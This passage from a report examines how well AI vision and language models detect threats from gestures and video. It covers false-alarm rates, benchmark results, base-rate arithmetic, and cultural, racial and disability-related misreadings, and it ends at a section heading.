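The same gap affects the other methods. Someone who writes a raised-arms rule can easily test it on colleagues acting aggressively without ever counting how many passengers stretch in a day. An anomaly detector may give a high score to any harmless behaviour missing from the normal videos it was trained on. Mandal and colleagues trained their detector on three categories, gun, knife and blunt object, with none for umbrellas, crutches or walking sticks.

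A vision-language model can judge videos without this special training, but the examples in its instructions may have a similar effect. Benschop and colleagues tested four small models on UCF-Crime with three sets of instructions. The first asked only for a description of the action, the second added a list of 13 crimes and other events plus "normal", and the third also included four example pictures with their labels. The table shows how often each model labelled stretches of normal video as something other than "normal".

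| Model | Description only | With list of labels | With list and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 11.3% | 21.7% | 68.7% |
| NVILA-8B | 6.7% | 5.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| VideoLLaMA-3-7B | 80.7% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

The four examples showed a shooting, a road accident, a fight and a theft. None showed a normal scene, and the description of the shooting began with a person with a raised arm. These examples may explain why Gemma and NVILA raised so many more false alarms. But the other two models' false-alarm rates fell, and Benschop and colleagues ran each test only once and did not try adding a normal example. The results show that instructions can greatly change the false-alarm rate, but not that harmless examples would have lowered it.

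Blurring people's faces to protect privacy can also cause false alarms. On another dataset of fights and normal scenes, it raised the false-alarm rate of all four models by 2 to 10.5 percentage points.

Some models make the opposite error. Yao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, whether clips of one to three seconds showed anything anomalous, and it usually answered that they were normal. With one prompt, it caught only 4.5% of the anomalous three-second clips in a widely used dataset called ShanghaiTech, although every alert was correct. When the researchers named the anomalies in advance by adding the dataset's own list to the prompt, the hit rate rose to 53.3%, but false alarms cut precision to 81.2%. On a second dataset with sharper pictures, no prompt produced a hit rate much above a third.

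### Choosing the right action for a gesture

*SafeGesture*, the August 2026 test in which GPT-4o recognised gestures far better than it chose responses, is the most direct evidence on whether these models can judge a gesture. Kim and colleagues used 100 photographs each of an open palm, a closed fist, a pointing finger, a finger held to the lips, a thumbs-up, and a hand with thumb and little finger extended as if making a phone call. They paired every photograph with eight settings:

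- a construction site where a crane is moving a load
- the area within reach of a working robot arm
- a road with moving traffic
- a crosswalk with a stopped car
- a hospital ward
- a care home
- a living room
- no information about the place at all

The model had to choose one of five actions: stop at once, warn or slow down, get help, do nothing, or verify because the evidence is unclear. All 100 photographs of a gesture have the same correct action in a given setting, so the test contains only 48 separate decisions.

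The table gives the results as shares of all 4,800 items. In an unnecessary intervention, the model named the gesture correctly but wrongly chose to stop, warn or get help. In a missed intervention, it named the gesture correctly but wrongly chose to do nothing or verify.

| | Gesture correct | Action correct | Unnecessary intervention | Missed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 53.3% | 2.9% | 20.4% |
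| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.9% | 39.5% | 33.1% | 1.9% |
| InternVL2 | 64.2% | 46.8% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 50.5% | 32.4% | 15.4% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.8% | 32.9% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Most common answer for each setting | – | 58.3% | – | – |

GPT-4o tended to underreport danger, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2 and Phi-3.5-Vision tended to overreport it. GPT-4o missed a needed intervention on 20.4% of all items. Half of the items required one, so it missed about two in five of those. In 200 items, someone alone in a hospital ward or care home made the phone-call gesture, and the correct response was to get help. GPT-4o chose to get help in 98 of them and to do nothing in the other 102. It was right 99.7% of the time in the living room, where the correct action was always to do nothing, and 17.2% of the time in the care home.

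LLaVA-NeXT's results show that a high hit rate can be misleading. It recommended an immediate stop in 99.4% of the cases that required one, but it did so by recommending a stop for 61.9% of all items, and five out of six of those recommendations were wrong.

The last row of the table comes from an answer sheet that ignores the photograph and gives the most common correct action for each setting. It beat all five models, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because writing the sheet requires already knowing the correct answers. GPT-4o's margin of error also includes 58.3%.

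Kim and colleagues therefore also calculated macro-F1, which combines precision and hit rate for each action and weights all five actions equally. A system cannot do well on this measure by repeating the most common answers. GPT-4o scored 52.6 and the answer sheet 37.3, so GPT-4o has some ability that the sheet lacks. The four open models scored between 23.3 and 32.4. The sheet described earlier that was based on the gesture instead of the setting scored 51.0, almost the same as GPT-4o.

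Apart from GPT-4o, the models almost never chose to verify what a gesture meant, as a guard could by walking over and asking. This was true even for a finger held to the lips, where verifying was the correct answer in seven of the eight settings. Qwen2.5-VL recognised that gesture 97.8% of the time but chose the right action only 1.0% of the time. When the prompt gave no information about the setting, the five models averaged only 19.5% accuracy.

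Some of the answers are open to dispute. For example, in the answer key, a crosswalk with a stopped car counts as less dangerous than a road with moving traffic, but a still photograph cannot show whether the car is about to pull away. People from other countries or occupations might also interpret some of the gestures differently. Kim and colleagues did not test people on the same items, so nobody knows whether 53.3% is far below human performance. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and no model released in 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

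### How newer models judge video

The best systems now do very well on violent video. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, tested several systems on whether a security operator would need to look at each of 799 clips, 499 of them violent. A single model that takes in both picture and sound scored 0.968 on F1, which combines precision and hit rate and has a maximum of 1. A system that gave a language model written observations from several programs all at once scored 0.967.

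However, most of the clips came from films, online videos and news, and most were clear-cut. Two people watched samples without knowing the labels, and the few clips they found difficult are closer to the cases a station's camera system has to classify. One answered "unsure" about a scene of threatening stares and about a tense confrontation, both labelled normal. The same person thought an operator should look at a clip in which motorcyclists close in on a car, also labelled normal, but the other disagreed. A high score on this test therefore shows that a model can recognise violence once it is visible or audible, but gives little evidence of whether it can recognise a threat beforehand.

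The two viewers also used sound or speech to judge 86% and 94% of the clips they thought an operator should see. Software that analyses silent video does not have that evidence.

Mokhtari and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt's wording could introduce false statements. In their first prompt, they told the model writing the descriptions not to mention things such as weapons or injuries unless they were visible. The model ended 91% of its descriptions with a denial such as "No weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries are visible", sometimes directly after describing a gun. With a more neutral prompt, only 6% of descriptions contained any denial. A false denial would make a system more likely to miss a threat, because a program or reviewer might rely on it.

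A second wording problem increased false alarms. The researchers' definition of a spoken threat included giving orders, and the software marked 715 lines of speech as threats, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When they limited the definition to threats of violence, the number fell to 129. They corrected both problems before running the main tests.

An object detector's errors can also affect the final decision. In one version of the system, a language model searched the stored observations step by step. It wrongly flagged 13 normal clips that it judged correctly when it received all the observations at once. In eight of those cases, false detections misled it, including supposed pistols and a rocket launcher. A search for weapons returned the detections without the surrounding descriptions that made them implausible. A system that sends weapon detections to a language model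 should therefore include descriptions of the rest of the scene.

Zhao and colleagues measured false alarms more directly, though for accidents rather than attacks. They showed 13 models 481 clips in which an accident was about to happen and 259 ordinary clips. Every 0.3 seconds, each model saw the latest three seconds of video and decided whether to warn someone. Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least one warning before the accident in 80.2% of the dangerous clips, but also gave at least one in 46.7% of the ordinary clips. Its false alarm rate was 81.9% for driving clips and 22.7% for clips from home and surveillance cameras.

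Models that caught more accidents generally raised more false alarms. No model's first warning was both correctly timed and about the right danger in more than 20% of the dangerous clips. Many warnings came before any sign of danger was visible, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to general activity rather than predicting what would happen next.

A model that judges a camera picture several times a second can raise many false alarms even if it is nearly always right. The ordinary clips lasted 42 seconds on average, so a model had to judge an average clip about 140 times. If it wrongly warned 1% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about three quarters of such clips. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring stretches of video are nearly identical and real errors therefore tend to cluster.

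A system that describes what is happening can also report things that did not happen. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems, three of them built on models released in 2026, on 27 recordings from British police officers' body cameras. Each system had to list events such as handcuffing, restraint or the use of a Taser. Depending on the system, 13.6% to 29.5% of the listed events were not fully supported by the recording. The researchers' own system had the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 14.2%.

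Not all of these events were invented, because the count includes duplicates and events that the footage only partly supported. An automated judge classified all the events, and it agreed with people on 96 of the 100 they checked separately. The sample is small, and most of the recordings came from news outlets, which tend to publish serious incidents. All four systems did worst on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, which is a bad sign for their use in tense situations.

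### Whether to call the police

The most direct test of the final judgement comes from home security cameras. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, used 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras posted publicly in 2019. Paid viewers labelled what each video showed. In 365, someone stole something, or broke or tried to break into a home or vehicle. In the other 563, someone waited at the door, left straight away or talked to the resident.

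The researchers gave frames from each video to GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked each model, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police.

The models rarely said that a crime was happening, and Gemini never did. But when the video showed no crime, GPT-4 advised calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. GPT-4's figure leaves out the many times it refused to answer. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, Claude advised calling the police about 45% of the time whether or not the video showed a crime.

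The models' recommendations depended only partly on what the person was doing. All three recommended calling the police much more often at night. Gemini treated someone who came to the door and left immediately, as a delivery driver does, about as suspiciously as someone stealing a parcel. After accounting for the activity and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the models had not been told where the videos came from.

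The harmless videos were probably harder to judge than a random day's recordings, since people tend to post clips of visitors who worried them. The prompt may also have encouraged suspicion by describing "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". Calling the police can also be reasonable before a crime has happened. Even so, a system that gave these answers would send police to many people who had only rung a doorbell. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

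*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) asked eleven language models to grade the urgency of emergency calls from written descriptions rather than video, varying the suspect's race, gender or religious appearance. These details made almost no difference when a violent attack was clearly under way, but their average effect was about 14 times as large when the situation was ambiguous, as with someone loitering or walking alone. The 34 largest differences all came from ambiguous situations, and religious appearance had the strongest average effect.

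## Why are most alarms false when real threats are rare?

If a detector caught 90% of the people who meant harm and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, almost all of its alarms would still be false, because almost nobody it watched would mean harm. Nobody has shown that a camera can detect hidden intent this accurately.

### A million travellers

In an invented example, one million travellers pass a detector, and ten of them have hostile intent. The detector flags nine of the ten, but it also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless travellers, or about 10,000 people. Only nine of the roughly 10,009 alarms are correct, a precision of about 0.09%.

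Bayes' rule gives the same result for any group. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

precision = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The chance that a flagged traveller is hostile equals the share of all travellers who are hostile and flagged, divided by that share plus the share who are harmless and flagged. Here this is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0099999), or about 0.0009.

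People often greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real because they confuse the share of attackers who set off the alarm with the share of alarms set off by attackers. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

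Catching more attackers hardly helps. If the detector flagged all ten hostile travellers, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 0.1%. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, the detector in the example could flag no more than nine harmless people. That is a false-alarm rate of about nine in a million, more than a thousand times lower than the example's 1%.

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of threats with the number of harmless people:

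odds after an alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before the alarm, the odds that a person is hostile are 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 90 to 100,000, or about 1 to 1,100, after an alarm. The alarm makes hostile intent about 90 times more likely, but the person it flags is still almost certainly harmless.

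*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the formula to calculate how strong a signal must be for an alarm to be as likely right as wrong. At a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio must be 99. At 3% it must be about 32, and for the travellers about 100,000. Pollanen applies this to scores that US courts use to predict violence by people awaiting trial. For COMPAS, one of the best-known of these tools, he estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 from records in one Florida county, where 17.3% of people were later arrested for violence and 47% of the "high risk" labels were right. At a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of serious violence before trial, about 12% of those labels would be right.

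Nobody knows the true number of hostile travellers, but even if there were 100 in the million instead of ten, only about 0.9% of alarms would be correct.

### What the classic papers found

Psychologists faced the same problem with their tests. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. The traveller detector fails this standard. A guard who assumed that everyone was harmless would make ten mistakes in a million, while the detector makes about 10,000. This comparison counts every mistake equally, but most people would accept some needless checks to prevent an attack. How many they should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which this report discusses later in connection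 with training and testing.

Axelsson studied software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% would be correct. But if it caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless events, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a detector can be, and that operators would soon learn to ignore one that was usually wrong.

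When he compared published test results with this requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting it. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most detectors of this type still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions got as low as 1 in 1,000. Computer logs are in some ways easier to judge than gestures, because software records them exactly and nothing blocks the view.

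When threats are rare, the absence of an alarm is also less reassuring than it looks. In the traveller example, 99.9999% of the people who set off no alarm are harmless, but so are 99.999% of all travellers. A vendor could therefore quote a similar figure for a detector that did almost nothing. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for the US government, found a widespread belief among security officials that someone who passed the test was "cleared". It warned that this belief could endanger security, because a spy could easily pass.

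### Why a second and third check help less than they should

If one alarm is weak evidence, an obvious remedy is to check again. Everyone the detector flags could go through a second check of the same quality, and everyone flagged again could go through a third. If the checks are independent, each further flag multiplies the odds that the person is a real threat by 90.

| | Hostile travellers still flagged | Harmless travellers still flagged | Precision |
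|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After two checks | 8.1 | about 100 | 7.5% |
| After three checks | 7.3 | about 1 | 88% |

Three mediocre checks would turn a nearly useless alarm into a good one, but they would miss almost three of the ten hostile travellers instead of one. The calculation also assumes that the second check wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless people whom the first one flagged. The first check flagged those people because they were carrying a long umbrella, swinging an arm to loosen a stiff shoulder, or standing where the camera angle made a hug look like a struggle. A second program that examines the same image may well make the same mistake.

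If the second check instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms and still flags all nine hostile travellers, about 5,000 harmless people remain flagged. The precision is then 0.18% rather than 7.5%, because the second check only doubles the odds that a flagged traveller is hostile.

Buying the second program from a different company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated. These were text tasks, so the figure does not apply directly to video, but it is a reason to doubt that one model can independently check another.

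A guard who opens a clip labelled "aggression" can be swayed by the label. The National Research Council pointed out that examiners who saw earlier examiners' results would probably agree with them more often and judge less accurately.

A different kind of evidence helps more. A microphone might pick up laughter, a camera on the other side might show the friend the first one missed, and a staff member could ask the person whether she needs help. Even these checks are not fully independent. A man having a panic attack may look alarming on both cameras and also alarm the staff member who speaks to him.

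The same difficulty affects systems that add up many small signs, as SPOT officers did. A nervous flyer may sweat, fidget and look at the exit, but if nervousness causes all three, they are not three independent pieces of evidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a rough formula for signs that tend to occur together over time. If whatever causes the signs typically lasts about 30 days, a year of daily observations provides about as much evidence as six independent observations.

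Checking for a long list of signs can also cause false alarms. In Pollanen's example, a system checks each person for 1,000 signs and flags anyone who shows at least 15. A harmless person has a 0.5% chance of showing each sign, and so shows five on average. About 226 people in a city of a million would reach 15 by chance. The chance of showing 15 particular signs is far below one in a trillion, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000.

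### One commuter checked 500 times

So far the calculations have concerned a crowd. For one harmless person, what matters is how often the system checks her. Suppose a commuter passes the same camera twice a day on 250 working days a year, and that the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, ten times lower than in the traveller example. If the errors are random:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

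Among 1,000 such commuters, the system would raise about 500 false alarms and flag nearly 400 people at least once.

In practice, false alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, because people move in habitual ways. If the software mistakes one man's way of swinging his bag onto his shoulder for a punch on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. In an extreme case, all 500 false alarms could concern one commuter whom the system flags on every trip, while the other 999 are never flagged. The false-alarm rate would still be 0.1%, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the alarms are a small nuisance for many people or a constant one for a few.

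Watching some people more closely than others can have a similar effect when a system flags anyone who shows a set number of signs. Pollanen compares two invented neighbourhoods of 100,000 people each, in which police look for 100 signs and flag anyone who shows three. In the more heavily watched neighbourhood, a harmless person is four times as likely to match any one sign. The system flags about 32,300 harmless people there, 23 times as many as the 1,400 in the other. The increase is more than fourfold because a person must match several signs to be flagged, and the chance of matching several grows faster than the chance of matching any one.

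### Training on many threats and watching for few

Researchers deliberately collect examples of threats, so a training set might be half fights. Even test sets usually contain far more violence than any real platform. In the violent-video test described earlier, a system that flagged every clip would have been right 62% of the time.

The National Research Council calculated how the share of guilty people affects the results of a lie detector that catches half of all liars. If half of the people tested are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, 81% of those who fail are lying. If one person in 1,000 is guilty, as in routine screening of staff, only 0.4% of those who fail the same test are lying. Across the range it examined, the council found that this share, called the base rate, mattered more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold.

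The mismatch also changes what a trained classifier's score means. The training loss described earlier is lowest when the score for a clip equals the share of violent clips among similar-looking clips in the training set. If half of the training clips are violent, a score of 0.9 means the odds of violence are nine to one, up from one to one before the clip is examined. On a platform where one clip in 100,000 shows violence, the starting odds are only about 1 to 100,000, so the same score means odds of about 9 to 100,000. A clip that a guard sees marked "90%" therefore has about one chance in 11,000 of showing violence.

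Engineers should correct the score for the real base rate so that the guard sees an accurate probability. But the correction keeps the clips in the same order, and Pollanen proves that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged. If the system raised an alarm only when the corrected probability passed 50%, a clip would need an original score above 0.99999. The system would then almost never raise an alarm and would miss most of the real attacks.

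The harmless examples can be unrepresentative as well as too few. Axelsson saw signs of this in a large US military test of intrusion detectors. When the organisers added new kinds of attack, hit rates fell sharply but false-alarm rates hardly changed. He suspected that the organisers had not varied the harmless background traffic, so the test did not measure how the detectors would handle unfamiliar but innocent activity. A gesture detector tested only in the quiet corridor where its training clips were filmed would also have a misleadingly low false-alarm rate, because the test would not include events such as a school group passing through.

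### When low precision is acceptable

Defenders of these systems reasonably argue that a first check can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Doctors use mammograms although most positive results are false, because a biopsy can follow. The traveller detector narrows a million people to about 10,000, including nine of the ten real threats. If a guard can dismiss each false alarm by looking at a picture for 30 seconds, checking them all takes about 83 hours. Pollanen limits his conclusions to serious decisions about individuals, such as detention, and does not rule out prediction for milder purposes.

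A screening method that produces many false alarms can still be useful if a more accurate check follows. A biopsy can show whether a tumour is there, and a guard can often see that an apparent club is an umbrella, or that a fight is real. But looking at a calm man cannot establish that he has no plan to attack. The National Research Council found no test known to be more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as the follow-up in screening for spies. Its later report on counterterrorism, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), described the scientific support for inferring terrorist intent from behaviour or bodily signals as "nonexistent". It accepted such monitoring at most as a preliminary screen before further investigation, and committee members could not agree that any of the techniques were ready even for that.

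False alarms are also acceptable only if the next step is a small burden on the person flagged. According to the same report, companies looking for fraud can tolerate some false alarms because contacting the customer usually settles the matter. Questioning each flagged traveller for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours and stop about 10,000 harmless people. A commuter whose habit triggers the alarm might be questioned twice a day. An alarm that sends armed officers is far worse for the person flagged, as later cases show.

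The other part of the defence is to watch a smaller group in which threats are more common. Suppose the same detector watches a locked train depot at night, where one person in 50 is there to cause damage. The odds before an alarm are 1 to 49, and a likelihood ratio of 90 raises them to almost 2 to 1. About 65% of the alarms would be right, with no improvement in the software. This assumes that the detector works as well on night workers as it did on travellers, which would need testing.

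Checking a smaller group of people reduces the share of false alarms when the group is chosen for a reason other than the gesture, such as a locked gate, a call from a passenger or a fight reported nearby. If one gesture alarm selects the people a second gesture alarm checks, both make the same errors, so the second check helps little.

Narrowing by type of person is less effective than it sounds. In a 2009 paper whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010), William Press examined a policy of screening people at least in proportion to how likely they were to be a threat. He found that even if the authorities knew these probabilities perfectly, the policy was no more efficient than choosing people at random, because screeners wasted effort repeatedly checking the same innocent people. Narrowing by place and time avoids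 some of that waste, though the cleaner who works in the depot every night would still be checked repeatedly. It also leaves everywhere else unwatched. If eight of the ten hostile people never go near the depot, the system there can have excellent precision and still miss all eight.

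## How do gestures differ between cultures, and who is misread most often?

Many of the movements that set off repeated false alarms come from upbringing, religion, disability or illness, so a detector can misread some groups more often than others. The evidence is strongest for race, because New York's police recorded millions of stops and what officers found. There is hardly any evidence for some other groups.

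### The same hand shape in different places

Gestures that accompany speech follow fairly similar patterns around the world, but people have to learn what their community's emblems mean (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, *Mind the Gesture*, 2025). Emblems also vary within a culture, between social groups and individuals (handbook chapter *Emblems*, 2024).

In his classic study *Gesture and Environment* (1941), the anthropologist David Efron compared Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe with southern Italian immigrants in New York. The Italians tended to make wide movements with the whole arm, while the Jewish immigrants kept their elbows closer to their bodies and often touched the person they were talking to. These differences had largely disappeared among people from both groups who had assimilated into American life. Efron was arguing against the racial theories of his time, and his result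 shows that people learn their gestures from those around them rather than inheriting them. A detector that reacts to large arm movements would have flagged the Italian immigrants more often than their assimilated relatives.

Desmond Morris and colleagues carried out a much larger survey for *Gestures* (1979), asking about 1,200 people in 40 places in Europe and around the Mediterranean what 20 gestures meant. Joining the thumb and forefinger in a ring meant "good" to many people, "zero" to many in France, and an obscene insult in parts of the eastern Mediterranean. Flicking the fingers forward from under the chin meant "go away" in northern Italy but "no" further south.

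The psychologists David Matsumoto and Hyi Sung Hwang drew up a standard list of messages and compared the emblems that different cultural groups use to express them, according to *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Emblematic Gestures* (2013), a page published by Matsumoto's company, Humintell. Their method can find messages that one group expresses with a gesture and another does not, which Morris's could not do because it started from a fixed set of gestures.

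Crossing the fingers wishes someone luck in the United States but can offend women in parts of Vietnam. All five people who judged the "OK" ring for Turkey called it hateful because of its homophobic meaning there. Kim and colleagues treat an open palm as a signal to stop in several of their settings, but in Greece, pushing an open palm towards someone's face is a traditional insult.

Few of these gestures signal that an attack is coming. An insulting gesture may start a fight, but the person who makes it may be the one who gets hit.

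### Distance, eye contact and prayer

People in Latin America and the Middle East tend to stand closer together than people in North America or northern Europe. Direct eye contact is welcome in France but can seem disrespectful in parts of Asia, such as Japan. Yerukola and colleagues list several gestures as offensive in some countries, including pointing with the index finger, beckoning, touching someone's head, showing the soles of the feet and using the left hand.

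A rule that flags raised arms only when another person is within a metre will prevent fewer false alarms in cultures where friends usually stand close together. An observer who treats avoiding eye contact as a sign of guilt will suspect people who look away out of politeness.

Prayer can also match an alarm rule. A Muslim traveller praying in a station bows, kneels and touches the ground with the forehead, which could set off a rule for detecting a person on the floor. Other worshippers raise both arms, which could also match a rule. These examples are inferred from how the rules work, and only a count on real cameras would show how common such alarms are.

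### What AI models know about local gestures

Yerukola and colleagues built a dataset called MC-SIGNS to test whether AI models know where a gesture causes offence. It contains 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. They took 181 pairs from sources such as travel advice and anthropological studies, and used language models to suggest countries where a gesture that offends Americans might be acceptable.

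The researchers then recruited 268 people and sought five judgements for each pair of gesture and country. The judges came from the same United Nations subregion as the country, though not always from the country itself. They rated whether other people there might find the gesture hateful, offensive, rude or harmless, and explained what it meant. The researchers counted a gesture as offensive if at least three judges rated it rude, offensive or hateful, or if even one rated it hateful.

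OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly labelled 87% of the offensive gestures in photographs but only 42% of the inoffensive ones. It therefore wrongly flagged 58% of the inoffensive gestures, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.87 / 0.58 = 1.5, so its "offensive" label was weak evidence. Results were worse with descriptions of the scene. GPT-4o and two other models that over-flagged gestures then correctly labelled 80% to 94% of the offensive gestures but only 15% to 33% of the others.

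The same model made the opposite error when the question changed. The researchers took ten gestures that are friendly or neutral in the United States and chose countries where they cause offence. They then asked questions such as whether the user could make the gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 82.8% of the time. A designer can therefore get a system that flags harmless gestures or one that misses offensive ones, depending on how the prompt describes the task.

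Some models were also more accurate in American contexts than elsewhere. Llama-3.2-11b-Vision, an open model from Meta, was 65% accurate in American contexts and 48.3% in others.

These results measure offensiveness rather than threat, so they are only indirect evidence about intent, but a threat detector must also account for how people nearby will interpret a gesture.

*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a second dataset from the same lead researcher, covers newer models and a wider range of behaviour. It contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the two images in each pair differ in one culturally important detail. In one Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with four fish in one image and three in the other. The number matters because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". People from each country checked the images.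 The prompt named the country, and the model had to classify what each image showed as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash got both images right in 25.3% of pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 22.7% and GPT-4o in 16.3%. Random guessing would succeed in about 11%. When accurate written descriptions replaced the images, GPT-5.2 rose to 45.3%, the best result of any model. The models had trouble seeing the important detail and also lacked the knowledge to interpret it. They did worst on countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia.

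Software generated or edited about 93% of the images, and the models did worse on the real photographs. Most of the norms also don't involve gestures. But the two leading models date from late 2025, so the gap in local knowledge was not limited to GPT-4o's generation.

Neither dataset tests whether a model can work out what a person from another culture is thinking. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) finds the same gap in earlier cultural tests, which ask models to recognise objects, places and practices.

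### The dispute over reading faces

Psychologists have had a similar argument about faces, and it has gone further. Many products that claim to recognise emotion assume that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for this assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They asked how often angry people scowl (a hit rate), how often people scowl for other reasons (a false-alarm rate), and whether the answers hold across cultures.

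The review concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that angry people often don't scowl. People also scowl when concentrating or confused. The review therefore found too little support for inferring someone's emotion from facial movement alone.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues replied that the review had focused on six emotions, with one stereotyped face for each. They argued that people express much more, and that researchers find clearer patterns when they measure a wider range of expressions. In 2021 Cowen's group published an analysis of six million online videos from 144 countries. Sixteen kinds of facial expression tended to occur in particular situations, such as fireworks or weddings, and about 70% of these links held across 12 regions of the world.

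This is good evidence that expressions have something in common across cultures, although the software learned to recognise them from labels supplied by English speakers in India. It links expressions to situations, but doesn't show what the people in the videos felt. Matsumoto and Hwang (2012), in *Culture and Emotion*, treat emotion as a product of both biology and culture.

Settling this dispute would not make threats detectable, because an angry man may have no plan to hit anyone.

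### People whose ordinary movements are unusual

Sign languages use quick, emphatic movements of both hands, often near the face. In American Sign Language, lowered eyebrows mark questions that ask who, what, where or why. Software that treats lowered brows and fast hands as anger could mistake a deaf woman asking where her train is for an angry person. MC-SIGNS leaves out sign languages, so a model could score perfectly on it and still make this mistake.

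In *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (2022), by Alliyza Lim, Robyn Young and Neil Brewer, observers watched recorded interviews and rated autistic adults as more deceptive and less credible than non-autistic adults. The study tested people's judgements of honesty, not software's judgements of danger, but a model that learns from people's judgements of who looks suspicious could pick up the same mistake.

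Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design in Toronto, informally tested learning systems meant to guide automated vehicles through crossings. She showed them a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and the systems would have driven on and hit her. When Treviranus tested them again after the developers had trained them on more data, they made the same error with greater confidence. This is one person's account of a few systems, but it suggests that extra examples of typical wheelchair users do not help, and may harm, someone who moves in an unusual way.

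Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere tested eight pedestrian-detection programs and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults. If a program cannot reliably find children, nobody should assume that it can tell whether a running child is playing or panicking.

Tics can make an arm jerk suddenly, and a tremor can make a hand shake as it reaches into a pocket. Someone who is drunk, or whose blood sugar is dangerously low, may stagger, shout or fall. There is little direct evidence on how often cameras misread these people. UCF-Crime and SafeGesture have labels for crimes and gestures but none for disability or health, so nobody can use them to calculate a false-alarm rate for these groups.

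An alert about someone who has collapsed can still be useful if it brings a first-aider instead of a guard.

### Race and the perception of a weapon

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues tested whether race affects how people see an object in someone's hand. Volunteers played a video game in which Black and white men appeared holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or wallet. The volunteers had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" as quickly as they could. They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When the time limit was tight, they also shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

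In a 2015 meta-analysis, Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies of this kind. They confirmed the differences in speed and found that people needed less evidence before shooting at Black targets. The effects were small on average.

In a later study by Correll's group, police officers showed the same bias in speed as the volunteers, but it affected their final decisions much less. Lois James and colleagues put officers in more realistic simulators and found that they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones. The officers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that race can affect how people interpret an ambiguous object when they have little time. A reviewer working through a queue of short clips also has to interpret ambiguous objects quickly.

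### "Furtive movements" in New York

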